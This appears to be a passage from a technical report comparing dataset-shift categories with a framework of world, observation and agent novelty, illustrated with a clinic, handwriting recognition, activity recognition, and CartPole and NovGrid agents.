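Their main result covers a clinic that never tested for resistance, but it requires two extra kinds of variable in the training data. One is a *proxy*, a noisy indicator of the hidden group, as a patient's region is of income. The other is a *concept* that mediates between inputs and label within each group, such as a physician's summary. If all variables are discrete, these are enough to determine $P_{tst}(y \mid x)$, even though the data never show which recovered group is which. The proof requires that inputs and proxies each have at least as many categories as there are groups. It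 also requires that every group in deployment occurred in training, so the method fails on an entirely new strain, much as the prior-correction formula fails on a new class.

### Changed mixture or changed mechanism?

The clinic could also explain its records without resistance. The manufacturer may have weakened the drug, raising the probability of persistence from 0.26 to 0.58 for every patient. This explanation fits the ages and outcomes equally well. In the toy problems, a few deployment labels could have decided between covariate shift and prior probability shift. Here both explanations predict the same $P(x,y)$, so no number of labels can decide between them.

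*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) sorts changes by where they occur in the causal process. *Target drift* is a change in the mechanism that produces the label. *Confounder drift* is a change in the distribution of a variable that influences both an input and the label. In the paper's medical example, severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If severe illness becomes more common, the observed relation between treatment and recovery may change, even though the treatment works as well as before for patients of a given severity. The average effect over all patients can also change, because the mix of patients has changed. When severity is unobserved, observational data alone cannot show that the effect at a given severity stayed the same.

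Barboza and colleagues' categories are sharper than concept shift, but they depend just as much on the choice of variables. They illustrate a changed mechanism with a patient who develops resistance to a drug, which alters the relation between dose and effect. In the clinic, resistance is a variable. The share of resistant cases changes, but the relation between strain and outcome stays constant. The spread of resistance therefore changes only a mixture if the modeller includes resistance in the diagram, and otherwise changes a mechanism.

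Data from many settings can give some indirect evidence of a hidden cause. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) distinguishes *intrinsic* shifts, which are changes in a variable's mechanism given all its causes, from *observed* shifts, which are the changes seen when hidden variables are left out. The clinic has an observed shift in outcomes without an intrinsic one. The paper treats variables that repeatedly shift between the same pairs of settings as the main candidates for a hidden influence. A clinic with only two years of records has just one pair of settings to compare.

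### A new thermometer

Storkey's chapter opens with a company that has developed pattern recognition software for its own cameras and wants to sell it for use on others. He calls this kind of change in measurement *domain shift*. Each input $x = f(x_0)$ is a measurement of an unchanging quantity $x_0$ that nobody observes. The function $f$ changes between training and deployment, while $P(y \mid x_0)$ stays the same. Domain shift also occurs when inflation changes what a price in yen means or poor light changes how a colour looks.

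Suppose the clinic swaps its Celsius thermometer for one that reads in Fahrenheit. A healthy patient's reading goes from 37 to 98.6, which is far outside the record, so the new reading is a faux novelty. In the latent-variable model, $P(w)$ stays the same and $P(x \mid w)$ changes. Converting the units fully corrects the change without new labels.

Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, automate such repairs for neural networks. They call a change *measurement shift* if recovering the features that the network used in training is enough to correct it. Their examples are new hospital scanners and different tissue staining. Before deployment, they save a histogram of each feature. After deployment, they keep the final classifier fixed and adjust the layers that extract features, starting with the earliest, until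 the histograms match again. They report better accuracy and calibration than earlier methods that also work without the original training data.

The repair relies on the world's distribution staying the same. Suppose tumours appear on 10% of the training slides and on 30% of those at a new hospital. If the features separate tumours from healthy tissue perfectly, matching the old histograms puts only 10% of the new slides in the tumour region, so at least two thirds of the tumours come out looking healthy. The method has then treated a change in the world as a fault in the sensor. Even when only the sensor has changed, a repair can correct a darkened image but cannot recover the contents of a completely black one, because further processing cannot add information about the world.

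Readings alone do not show which kind of change has occurred. If recorded temperatures are one degree lower on average, the thermometer may be off or the patients may have less fever. The clinic can find out by measuring something of known temperature. The corridor serves as the known reference in the example from Boult and colleagues. We can call the glitch a faux novelty because we already know that the scene is static.

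The three categories handle measurement rather awkwardly. Illness affects temperature, so under the causal definitions of Moreno-Torres and colleagues, a new thermometer changes $P(x \mid y)$ but not $P(y)$. That makes it concept shift, although no concept has changed. Eastwood and colleagues cite that paper's section on concept shift as a contrast to measurement shift. By concept shift they mean cases like "desk chair", which refers to different-looking objects in two image collections.

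The classification also depends on where the labels come from. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether digitally editing an image before it was labelled could have changed its label. If the label for a photograph of a skin lesion comes from a biopsy, editing the photograph could not have changed it, and a new camera again changes $P(x \mid y)$. If a dermatologist labels the lesion by looking at the photograph, editing could have changed the label. The label then depends on $x$ rather than directly on $w$, which the latent-variable model above does not allow for. If the dermatologist reads photographs as before, the new camera causes only a covariate shift.

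### Missing from the summary

*Causal machine learning for healthcare and precision medicine* lists three kinds of shift from the work of Castro and colleagues: population shift between groups of patients, acquisition shift between sites or scanners, and annotation shift between the people who label the data. These correspond closely to changes in $P(w)$, $P(x \mid w)$ and $P(y \mid w)$. Shift theory therefore separated the world from its observation before Boult and colleagues published their framework in 2021. Storkey had already described the essentials of this separation in 2009, using domain shift for the sensor and source component shift for hidden causes.

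Moreno-Torres and colleagues include neither of Storkey's terms among their categories, even though they took their notation from the 2009 book. They mention faulty sensors only as a reason why some places supply more data than others, which they treat as sample selection bias. They also remark that the book does not mention concept shift. The two omissions are probably related. If a description contains only $x$ and $y$, a hidden cause or a changed instrument has to appear as a change in $P(y \mid x)$ or $P(x \mid y)$, and concept shift is the category for such changes when the other factor stays constant.

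The hidden variable also explains the odd definition of covariate shift that they found, in which $P(y \mid x)$ changes. Cieslak and Chawla, who proposed the definition, attribute the change to a latent variable. The clinic example fits their definition exactly, because the covariate that shifted is missing from the clinic's data. *Learning When the Concept Shifts* (2024) notes that concept shifts arising from unobserved confounding have received comparatively little attention in research on domain adaptation.

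Novelty theory still has a term for a single corrupted frame, which is not a change of distribution, and it treats the agent's own verdict separately. Boult and colleagues also predict that novelty problems will be harder when world and observation dissimilarities disagree, for example because the world differs in variables that the agent cannot perceive. The clinic example is consistent with this prediction, since the lowest possible error rate is 42% in the clinic and 10% in the laboratory. However, disagreement alone is not enough to make a prediction task harder. Replacing brindled dogs with tigers does not make it harder to classify animals as birds or mammals, and an unseen second cart would not make a balancing task harder if it never touched the first. According to the latent-variable model, the label must also depend on something that the sensor leaves out.

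## Handwriting by unfamiliar writers

A handwritten page contains a text and shows its writer's style. A clerk who wants the words typed out would want a program to ignore an unfamiliar style, while a historian trying to identify a manuscript's scribe would want the program to notice it. In *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty*, Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues (2021) built and tested a program for both purposes. They defined novelty using the framework of Boult and colleagues, which two of them, Derek Prijatelj and Walter Scheirer, had also worked on.

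### One page, three tasks

The program receives an image of one handwritten line. In *transcription*, it turns the line into typed characters. In *writer identification*, it names the writer or reports that the writer is new. In *appearance identification*, it classifies the look of the whole image, for example as a clean scan or antique paper, or reports that the appearance is new.

In the study's theory of novelty, the world consists of handwritten pages. The perceptual operator is a camera or scanner, possibly followed by software that extracts features from the image. The experience record is simply the training set, plus what the program learns indirectly from the validation data used to tune it. The datasets' labels serve as the oracle. Prijatelj and colleagues also mention distances with a threshold, but in the main experiments the labels settled what was new. If $y_T(w)$ is the label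 of page $w$ for task $T$, the simplest dissimilarity function with this effect is

$$\mathcal{D}_{w,T}(w,\check{w}) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } y_T(w) = y_T(\check{w}) \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with a threshold of one half. A page is then a world novelty if and only if no recorded page has its label, which makes it an instance of a new class. At the world level, then, the study's theory only renames something that distributions could already describe. The oracle has another duty with a familiar counterpart. If the label frequencies in a dataset differ from those in the world, it supplies weights to correct them, much as a statistician would for prior probability shift.

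### A different shift for each task

The same change to a page is a different kind of shift depending on the task.

| Change | Transcription | Writer identification | Appearance identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| New writer | covariate shift | new class | covariate shift |
| New background | covariate shift | covariate shift | new class |
| New character | new class | covariate shift | covariate shift |

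The framework divides the cases in much the same way, because its dissimilarity functions depend on the task. In appearance identification, for example, the study treats unfamiliar writers and texts as irrelevant novelties, which the program does not have to detect.

The table simplifies a little. As with the tiger, the label set determines what counts as a new class. If the transcription labels were whole lines instead of characters, almost every test line would be a new class, because few sentences occur twice. One of the study's two collections does not identify its writers, so the researchers labelled all its lines "unknown writer".

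It is also not quite right that a new writer leaves $P(y \mid x)$ unchanged in transcription. Suppose that an upright stroke with a long flag at the top is a 7 in 95% of training cases. A new writer puts a flag on every 1 and a crossbar on every 7, so for this writer the same stroke is always a 1. The probability of "7" given that mark has fallen from 0.95 to zero. The writer is then a hidden cause, like the bacterial strain at the clinic, and a program that knew the writer's habits could resolve the ambiguity. (Under the causal definitions, a new hand would count as concept shift in any case, like the move from MNIST to USPS digits.)

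Other work on transcription adapts the recogniser to new writers. *MetaHTR* (Bhunia, 2021) adjusts a recogniser to a writer's style from very few samples, with an average gain of 5–7%. *Towards Writing Style Adaptation in Handwriting Recognition* (Kohút, Hradiš and Kišš, 2023) describes the large number of very different styles as one of the field's challenges. *The Paleographer's Eye Ex Machina* (Grieggs, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) uses computer vision to help humanists identify scribes, so the task is to recognise the hand itself.

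### What the 2021 program could do

The main experiments combined IAM, a collection of English handwriting by 431 people, with RIMES, a collection of French mail. The researchers put half of the IAM writers into both the training and the test data. They divided the other half so that every test set included some writers absent from training.

The transcription system was a neural network with one extra output for unknown characters. It got 94.9% of characters and 87.0% of words right, and correctly judged whether a line contained an unknown character for 96.6% of lines. The last figure is less impressive than it looks because the extra output had its own training examples, including crossed-out words and French accented letters, so many of the "unknown" characters in the test were of a kind the network had seen. Some rare characters appeared only in the test data, but the score combines them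 with the others. The accented letters also came only from the French collection, so the network may have judged some lines by their language or appearance.

For the other two tasks, the researchers used the Extreme Value Machine, a classifier that estimates how likely an input is to belong to each known class and labels the input novel if the highest estimate falls below a threshold. It worked best with a simple set of features, a *histogram of oriented gradients* (HOG), which counts how often the edges in an image run in each direction. With these features, it labeled 65.2% of lines correctly in writer identification and correctly classified 87.5% as known or new.

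With features taken from the transcription network, the two figures were 70.6% and 43.8%. These cannot both be accuracies for the same set of decisions, because a line given the right label, including "novel", is also correctly classified as known or new, so the second figure should never be lower than the first. The best result for appearance identification, 78.7% and 63.9%, has the same problem, so I would not rely on these detection figures.

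A larger experiment ran about 55,000 tests, using some 5,500 designs in ten different orders each. Every test was a stream of 512 to 1,024 lines that began with lines by 50 known writers and later introduced new writers, altered letters, new pens or new backgrounds. The program transcribed 82% of characters correctly in familiar lines and 62% in novel ones. Its accuracy in identifying the writer fell from 72% to 22%. These figures are averages, and results differed widely between the types of change.

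| Alteration | Correct novelty verdicts | Characters correct | Writer among top three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes shaded around the words | 59% | 88% | 91% |
| Antique paper | 40% | 80% | 39% |
| Letters with inverted pixel values | 33% | 71% | 94% |
| Blue ink | 98% | 78% | 53% |
| Rainbow paper | 98% | 25% | 54% |
| Gaussian noise | 100% | 14% | 16% |

Noticing a change and coping with it are clearly separate abilities. The program recognised every noisy background as new but could hardly read the text on it. It overlooked many of the shaded boxes and read those lines at least as well as ordinary ones. (The training data had included versions of the boxes and of antique paper, so neither was entirely new.)

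The study also measured the dissimilarity between two writers by adding up the differences in their average pen pressure, slant, word spacing and letter size. Prijatelj and colleagues expected new writers to be easier to detect the more they differed from all known writers, but the correlation between dissimilarity and detection was only 0.12. They suspect that the new writers varied too little and that the four features miss essential parts of a person's style. In the framework, then, a dissimilarity function can look reasonable and still be almost unrelated to what a program detects.

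The program also formed a baseline from the early lines of a test, then weighted its decisions about later lines by how far the distribution of lines had moved from that baseline. This reduces false alarms, because one odd line is weak evidence that the world has changed. False alarms also became fewer and less variable as the share of novel lines rose. So a program designed around the novelty framework relied on a comparison of distributions to judge single lines.

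These were baseline results, and the study reported much room for improvement. This report includes them to show how researchers turned the framework's definitions into an experiment, but they don't indicate how well current systems read handwriting.

### From handwriting to video

*Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2022) applied the framework to programs that recognise what people are doing in video clips. Its benchmark starts with 409 activities and adds 309 more in ten steps. At each step, a program first classifies clips without help, then receives correct labels for all, half or none of the new training clips.

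The programs did poorly at recognising new activities. One test step had 4,892 clips of known activities and 163 of new ones, so a program that never reports anything new would be right about novelty 96.8% of the time. A classifier that received all the labels behaved almost like this, with an accuracy that nearly matched the share of known clips. To expose this behaviour, the study also reports *normalised mutual information*, which is 0 if a program's answers carry no information about the correct ones and 1 if they determine them. When programs had to sort new activities into separate groups, most scores were below 0.1 and none exceeded 0.4.

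The study distinguishes two ways for an activity to be novel. It is "novel-to-evaluator" if the program has never received a clip of it, and "novel-to-predictor" if the program has not learned its label. If clips of people ironing their hair appear at one step and the program gets no labels for them, then at the next step the activity is no longer novel to the evaluator, who has it on record, but is still novel to the predictor. Boult and colleagues' experience record corresponds to novelty to the evaluator, while most of the study's measurements use novelty to the predictor.

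In *Hi-OSCAR*, McCarthy, Quirijnen and colleagues (2025) say the gap between real-life activities and those in any labelled sensor dataset is insurmountable, and they present a classifier meant to handle unseen activities.

### Whose novelty is agent novelty?

In the handwriting study, world novelty corresponds to a new class, but agent novelty does not correspond to any category of dataset shift. Those categories describe $P(x,y)$ in training and in deployment, while agent novelty depends on what a program does with $x$.

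The handwriting study tested its main program and a "closed-world" writer identifier that could only answer with one of the 50 known names. When both programs have the same training and test lines, the shift is the same for both. But no line is ever an agent novelty for the closed-world program, whereas the main program reports many. By the test set out at the start, novelty theory here distinguishes two situations that a comparison of distributions does not.

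We could capture the difference by adding the program's verdict $\hat{y}$ as a third variable and comparing $P(x,y,\hat{y})$ between programs. Quantification methods already use the share of inputs that a classifier assigns to each class. But this comparison goes beyond the shift categories, which describe the data and don't depend on any classifier.

Allowing a program to answer "novel" had no clear benefit for naming writers. The closed-world identifier, which lacked that option, named 99% of familiar writers correctly, compared with 72% for the main program. On novel lines, they scored 24% and 22% respectively. These scores don't isolate the effect of the option, because the two programs also used different features and classifiers. In addition, many of the novel lines were by known writers with an altered pen or background, so the right answer for those lines was still the writer's name.

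Agent novelty also doesn't cover every error, because the framework excludes confident wrong matches. If the program confidently attributes a stranger's line to writer 12, it ends up in the same state as when it recognises writer 12 correctly. If it mistakes writer 12 for writer 31, the mistake causes regret but need not involve novelty at any level. Lowering the program's threshold for a confident match can therefore remove agent novelties without making any writer more familiar.

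Liu and colleagues extend the agent's side of novelty to include novel interpretations of the world, and even internal states that correspond to nothing physical.

### The subtypes of novelty

World, observation and agent novelty can each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. The examples in this table are from writer identification, and the last column gives the corresponding outcome in detection theory.

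| World | Observation | Agent | Subtype | Example | Detection outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | unanimous | the program reports a stranger's distinctive hand as new | hit |
| yes | yes | no | ignored | it assigns that hand to a known writer | miss |
| yes | no | yes | imperceptible | a stranger's scan looks like a known hand, but the program reports a new writer | hit |
| yes | no | no | imperceptible and ignored | it assigns the same scan to the known writer | miss |
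| no | yes | yes | faux | a scanner streak makes it report a known writer as new | false alarm |
| no | yes | no | faux and ignored | it recognises the writer despite the streak | correct rejection |
| no | no | yes | faux | it reports a clean, familiar line as new | false alarm |
| no | no | no | no novelty | it treats a familiar line as familiar | correct rejection |

The activity study gives separate names to some combinations that share a single name here. It calls a correct report without observable evidence "unverifiable novelty". Such a report may be a lucky guess or rest on prior knowledge. It calls a false alarm that comes from the program alone "faux agent novelty", for example when a program sees someone walking three dogs and reports a new activity.

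Each row then has four cells, according to whether the world regret and the observation regret exceed their thresholds. If neither does, the novelty is *managed*. In the handwriting study, one example is a text in a new language with familiar characters, which barely affects character transcription. If only one does, the novelty is a *nuisance*. Suppose damp has erased a word and the program makes the best guess that the scan allows. Its observation regret is zero, but its world regret is positive if the guess is wrong.

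Usage is less consistent than the table suggests. Boult and colleagues define managed novelty as a kind of world novelty, but their own table also includes "managed faux" novelties, where the world is familiar. Both recognition studies quote the definition of nuisance novelty as a disagreement between regrets, then use the term more loosely for anything new that is irrelevant to the task, such as the colour of a dancer's shirt.

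### Hits, misses and false alarms

Detection theory sorts a detector's decisions into four outcomes, according to whether a signal was present and whether the detector reported one. A critic could say that the subtypes are just new names for these outcomes. The activity study partly supports this criticism, since it calls unanimous novelty the "True Positive case" and describes faux agent novelty as a false positive.

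The observation column is the reply. Suppose a library scans 100 lines written in an ink that is new to its collection, and its program reports 60 of them as new. Detection theory counts 40 misses. If 35 of those 40 look exactly like ordinary black ink in the library's greyscale scans, a better recogniser could recover only five, except by guessing, and the library needs a colour scanner. If only five of the misses look ordinary, the scanner is adequate and the recogniser is responsible for the other 35. With $W$, $O$ and $A$ for world, observation and agent novelty, the miss rate splits into these two sources:

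$$P(\neg A \mid W) = P(\neg O, \neg A \mid W) + P(O, \neg A \mid W)$$

This is 0.35 + 0.05 in the first library and 0.05 + 0.35 in the second. The four outcomes of detection theory are the same in both.

The critic can answer that we may apply detection theory twice, once to the scanner as a detector of new inks and once to the recogniser as a detector of whatever the scanner preserves. That seems correct, and it makes the framework's contribution modest. The framework requires an account of the intermediate measurement, here the scanner's output, which a single table of hits and misses leaves out.

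Neither recognition study reports that measurement. The handwriting study treats agent novelty as equivalent to what it calls perceptual novelty, because the program's state is its predicted label. This merges two of the three columns and leaves the four outcomes of detection theory. The activity study defines the columns separately but does not measure observation regret, which would require more information about the cameras and recordings. An experimenter could estimate the missing column by asking human experts to judge from the scans alone.

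The column also depends on whether feature extraction counts as part of perception. The program detected inverted letters only a third of the time. A likely reason is that HOG features, in their usual form, record the direction of an edge but not which side of it is darker, so inverting the letters hardly changes them. The inversion is an imperceptible novelty if feature extraction belongs to the perceptual operator, as the handwriting study allows, and an ignored novelty if it belongs to the program.

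Detection theory describes the trade-off between misses and false alarms as the threshold moves, which the subtypes leave out. The threshold in the handwriting study was the point where the two error rates were closest to equal on the training and validation data. The threshold in the activity study allowed a 10% error on known activities. At the test step with 4,892 known and 163 new clips, a 10% false alarm rate would produce 489 false alarms. Even if the program caught every new clip, only a quarter of its reports of novelty would be right. If half of the clips showed new activities, 91% of its reports would be right at the same threshold. The reliability of an agent novelty therefore depends on how common new classes are, which is given by $P(y)$.

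## CartPole with changed forces

In CartPole, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, each action affects what the agent observes next, whereas the handwriting program's mistakes had no effect on the next line it received. A pole stands on a cart, and the agent pushes the cart left or right fifty times a second to keep the pole within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre of its track. Boult and colleagues use CartPole to work out a complete theory of novelty, with its own dissimilarity function and measure of regret.

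The world state includes gravity, the masses of the cart and pole, the pole's length, the strength of a push and any constant horizontal force on the cart. The perceptual operator passes on only the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. No single observation reveals gravity, because a pole leaning three degrees gives the same reading on the Moon as on Earth. But the pole falls more slowly on the Moon, so the next readings differ. Changed gravity can therefore be an observation novelty even if each reading is familiar on its own, because the definition includes how one state leads to another.

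### Comparing two worlds by what happens next

Boult and colleagues use a dissimilarity function that compares predictions. They reject the simplest function, the ordinary distance between two world states, because it depends on the choice of units and ignores how much each quantity matters. That distance would also be nonzero for two runs in the same world if the pole started at different angles.

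Take an agent that acts optimally in the old world $w$ and run it in the new world $\check{w}$. At each step, put the state it observes, $\check{x}_t$, into both worlds, apply the same action in both, and compare the next observations. The dissimilarity is the squared difference, averaged over steps and starting states:

$$\mathcal{D}_o(w,\check{w}) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\,\big\|\,\mathcal{P}\big(T(M(w,\check{x}_t),\,a_t^{old})\big) - \mathcal{P}\big(T(M(\check{w},\check{x}_t),\,a_t^{old})\big)\big\|^2$$

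Here $M(w,x)$ is the world $w$ with its four observed numbers replaced by $x$, $T$ advances the physics by one step, and $a_t^{old}$ is the action that would be best in the old world. The result is the prediction error of an agent that expects the old physics to hold in the new world.

Two states from the same world always have dissimilarity zero, wherever the cart and pole start. The function therefore compares the rules of two worlds rather than individual states, which brings it close to the distribution-level reading. It is asymmetric because the actions come from the old world's best agent and the states from the new world. The units of gravity no longer matter, but the units of angle still do, because the error adds the cart's movement to the pole's rotation. Recording angles in degrees instead of radians would multiply the pole's contribution by about 3,300.

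### Which changes affect the agent

Boult and colleagues tested a near-optimal agent that cannot learn. It uses assumed values for gravity, the forces and other parameters to simulate each of the two possible pushes one step ahead. It then chooses the push that should leave the pole closer to upright. It gives the pole's angle a weight of 1, the pole's angular velocity a weight of 0.005, and the cart's position and velocity no weight.

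The dissimilarity, estimated from 20 sampled starting states, grew as the actual pushing force or horizontal force moved away from the value that the agent assumed. But the agent balanced the pole as well as before when gravity, pole length or the pushing force changed moderately, even though its simulation used the wrong values. It failed only at extremes where no agent could succeed, such as a push too weak to counter gravity or strong enough to throw the pole past its limit at once. A horizontal force did lower performance, and lowered it more the further the force was from the value that the agent assumed.

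A simplified calculation explains most of the agent's tolerance, which Boult and colleagues call surprising. Let $b$ be the pole's predicted lean to the right if nobody pushes, using the weights above, and let $k$ be the amount by which a push changes it. Pushing right leaves a lean of $b-k$, and pushing left leaves $b+k$. The agent chooses whichever is closer to zero, so it pushes right whenever $b$ is positive, regardless of the size of $k$. A wrong pushing force affects only $k$, so it changes no decision. Gravity and pole length also affect $b$, but they rarely change its sign when the pole is near upright.

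A constant horizontal force to the right reduces the lean by some amount $h$ at every step. An agent that doesn't account for this force still pushes right whenever $b$ is positive, although it should push left when $b$ is between 0 and $h$.

The dissimilarity function cannot distinguish a stronger push from an added horizontal force. The agent is wrong about the total force on the cart by 2, whichever way it pushes, both when the pushing force rises from 10 to 12 and when the push stays at 10 but a horizontal force of 2 appears. The velocities after one step depend linearly on the force, so at any given state the squared prediction errors are equal (about 0.005 near upright with the default values). The two changes are therefore about equally dissimilar from the old world, but only the horizontal force calls for different actions.

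These results come from an agent that has the equations of motion and lacks only the right constants. A neural network trained on examples from one world doesn't have these equations, and it may respond badly to states it never encountered in training, even if the best action is obvious.

### The same cart as dataset shift

Reinforcement learning data is not divided into inputs and labels. According to *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), because the data has no label space, researchers often use "out-of-distribution detection" and "anomaly detection" interchangeably, and some of their definitions seem to conflict. One way to apply the shift categories is to treat the current state and action $(s,a)$ as the input and the next state $s'$ as the output. The input then causes the output, as covariate shift requires under the causal definitions.

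A new pushing force or a horizontal force changes $P(s' \mid s,a)$, so it is a concept shift in the dynamics. This label is exact only for the first push, when the starting states still come from the old distribution. The new physics then leads to different states, so $P(s,a)$ changes as well. By the second push, the case belongs with the remaining shifts, which are supposedly impossible to handle. Yet the look-ahead agent copes with changed gravity without adapting, so the category doesn't indicate how hard this shift is for the agent.

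The dissimilarity function of Boult and colleagues has a close equivalent in this vocabulary. Suppose that each of the four observed numbers includes a little Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next states under the new and old physics is then

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{new}(s' \mid s,a)\,\|\,P_{old}(s' \mid s,a)\big) = \frac{\|\mu_{new}-\mu_{old}\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

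where $\mu_{new}$ and $\mu_{old}$ are the two predictions. Averaged over the states that the agent meets in the new world, this is the term $\mathrm{KL}_{Y \mid X}$ that DetectShift uses to test for a change in $P(y \mid x)$. Apart from the constant $2\sigma^2$, it is also the CartPole dissimilarity. At this level, novelty theory has renamed a measure of concept shift.

As with the clinic's strain test, the category of shift depends on which variables count as input. If the input includes gravity and the forces, the same physical laws cover both worlds, so a change in gravity is a covariate shift. The framework includes gravity in its world state, so the change is a covariate shift under its definitions.

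### States that the agent helps to choose

A spam filter's verdict does not usually affect the next message, but an agent's push affects the next state. With $d_t(s)$ for the probability of being in state $s$ at step $t$ and $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions,

$$d_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} d_t(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a)$$

The distribution of inputs can change because the physics changed, because the agent changed its policy, or both. Covariate shift can therefore occur without any change in the environment.

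Suppose an agent learns by copying an expert who never lets the pole lean more than two degrees. The agent copies correctly on 99% of steps, but a single mistake takes the pole beyond two degrees, where the agent has no training examples. After 200 steps, or four seconds, the chance that the pole has stayed within two degrees is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%, even though the physics is the same in training and deployment.

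The agent's choices can also hide a change. NovGrid, a test environment by Balloch and colleagues, includes a grid world where lava ends the episode at first but later becomes harmless, which can open a shorter route to the goal. An agent that has learned to avoid lava takes its old route and records only transitions that follow the old rules. Its data contain no shift, although $P(s' \mid s,a)$ has changed for states and actions that it never tries. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, some exploration algorithms found the new route and others never did. Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment, also failed to find it.

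The CartPole dissimilarity would be zero in this case too, because it averages only over states that the old world's best agent reaches. But if a longer route counts as a loss, the agent has regret. When the pushing force changes, the dissimilarity is positive but the agent has no regret.

### Regret and excess risk

In CartPole, the loss at each step is 1 if the pole or the cart goes past its limit and 0 otherwise. Regret is measured against the best action in the new world. (Boult and colleagues write $a^*$ for this best action and also for the action of the agent optimised for the old world. If both symbols meant the same action, the regret would always be zero.)

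If the horizontal force exceeds 10, no sequence of pushes can counteract it, and the pole falls. The agent's performance score would drop sharply, but its regret would be zero because it had no better option. If the agent fails under a weaker horizontal force that another agent could handle, its regret is positive, and learning the new force would help.

Statistical learning theory already makes this distinction. The *risk* of a classifier is its expected loss in deployment, and its *excess risk* is its risk minus the lowest possible risk. Expected observation regret equals excess risk under the deployment distribution if the regret is measured against the best use of the same observations.

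World regret uses a better-informed standard. After resistance spread, the clinic's old rule had an excess risk of 16 percentage points relative to the best rule without a strain test and 48 relative to the laboratory's rule. The 32-point difference is due to the missing test. The framework names the two comparisons separately, but a statistician can make both by computing excess risk with two sets of inputs.

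Sequential tasks complicate the formula. When the pole is near upright, a push with the default force turns it by only about 0.17 degrees in one step, so the two pushes lead to angles about a third of a degree apart. If the loss covers only the next step, the choice of push affects it only when the pole or cart is almost at its limit. An agent could make a long series of bad pushes without accumulating any regret, and by the time the pole was certain to fall, neither push would be better than the other.

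A better definition counts later losses as well. Let $V_t(s)$ be the lowest expected loss from state $s$ until the end of the episode, and let $Q_t(s,a)$ be the expected loss after taking action $a$ there and acting optimally from then on. The long-run regret of an action is $Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)$. These regrets add up to the policy's excess risk:

$$J(\pi) - J^{*} = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,Q_t(s_t,a_t) - V_t(s_t)\,\big]$$

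where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total loss in the new world and $J^{*}$ the lowest possible. The equation holds because $Q_t$ equals the immediate loss plus the expected value of $V_{t+1}$ at the next state, so the $V$ terms cancel between successive steps. The expectation is over the states that the agent itself reaches, which an ordinary classifier's excess risk does not require.

So regret doesn't change the total loss, but it shows which decisions the loss came from. If the pole falls after four seconds, regret could identify a wrong push in the first second.

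Theories of shift also address whether a change calls for different actions. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) treats changes in the environment as interventions on a causal process. It considers only tasks where some of these changes alter the best policy, since adaptation would otherwise be trivial. CartPole meets that condition when a horizontal force varies, but would hardly meet it if the only changes were moderate ones in the pushing force.

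### A second cart that nobody can see

Boult and colleagues also imagine a second cart that the agent cannot observe and that never affects the first. If the second cart changes, the world dissimilarity is positive and the observation dissimilarity is zero, so the change is an imperceptible novelty.

The distribution of the four observed numbers, the agent's pushes and the states that follow does not change, so there is no dataset shift in these variables. As with other hidden causes, the change appears as a shift once the second cart is included among the variables.

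It is also doubtful whether the example should count as novelty under the framework's own rules. Those rules make dissimilarity depend on the task, and the second cart is irrelevant to balancing the first pole, so a dissimilarity function for that task could reasonably return zero. The second cart becomes relevant if the task also includes reporting changes in the world. The agent would then fail at part of its task, although nothing it observed could have helped it do better. Boult and colleagues class this as an imperceptible nuisance novelty, because the world regret and observation regret differ.

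They contrast this with an invisible pendulum above the pole that sometimes hits it. An observer who could see the pendulum would push the cart in time, so world regret and observation regret can differ here too. But the difference alone isn't evidence of novelty. If the pendulum had been swinging the same way since training began, the two regrets would still differ even though nothing had changed.

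### The NovGrid claim

Balloch and colleagues call novelty adaptation a superset of domain shift and domain adaptation. They use "domain adaptation" to mean the problem where training and deployment have the same features but different distributions over them, which excludes changes in how the environment works. In one of their examples of such a change, a yellow key opens a door before the novelty, and only a blue key opens it afterward.

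Their conclusion follows from their definition of domain adaptation, which covers little more than a change in $P(x)$. Dataset shift is broader. In the door example, the input is an agent at the door trying to open it with a blue key, and the output changes from "still closed" to "open". This changes $P(s' \mid s,a)$, so it is concept shift in the dynamics.

Researchers also studied such changes in sequential tasks long before NovGrid. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, trace one approach back to two papers from 2005. Instead of a single rule for how states follow one another, it considers a whole set $\mathcal{U}$ of possible rules and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

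$$\max_{\pi}\;\inf_{P \in \mathcal{U}}\; J_R(\pi; P)$$

where $J_R$ is the expected total reward. For CartPole, $\mathcal{U}$ could contain the physics for every horizontal force between −5 and 5. Chen and colleagues list this as work on dynamics shift, one of several kinds of shift in reinforcement learning.

NovGrid is also narrower than shift theory in one respect, because it keeps the agent's goal and reward fixed. Balloch and colleagues say that changes to these matter in the real world but leave them to future work. Chen and colleagues include changed rewards and costs among the standard kinds of shift. As these papers define the two fields, each covers some changes that the other leaves out.

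NovGrid adds a classification of novelties by their effect on the best solution. The best solutions are longer after a *barrier* novelty, such as a door that now requires two keys, and shorter after a *shortcut* novelty, such as lava becoming harmless. After a *delta* novelty, such as the switch from the yellow key to the blue one, the best solution is as good as before, but the old policy may fail. No measure of distance between distributions provides this information, because locking a door and unlocking one can change the world by the same amount. One could work it out from complete descriptions of both worlds, as one could $J^{*}$.

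Balloch and colleagues tested the change of keys on an agent trained with PPO, a common learning algorithm. After 500,000 training steps, they switched the keys, and the agent's score fell to 0.05 above that of an agent acting at random. The agent needed about 300,000 more steps to settle at a score of 0.8.

NovGrid also uses "world novelty" differently from the original. It counts everything except the agent's decision-making as part of the environment, including the agent's sensors. A deteriorating camera is therefore a world novelty in NovGrid, whereas Boult and colleagues would treat it as a change in the perceptual operator.

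### Five sources of shift

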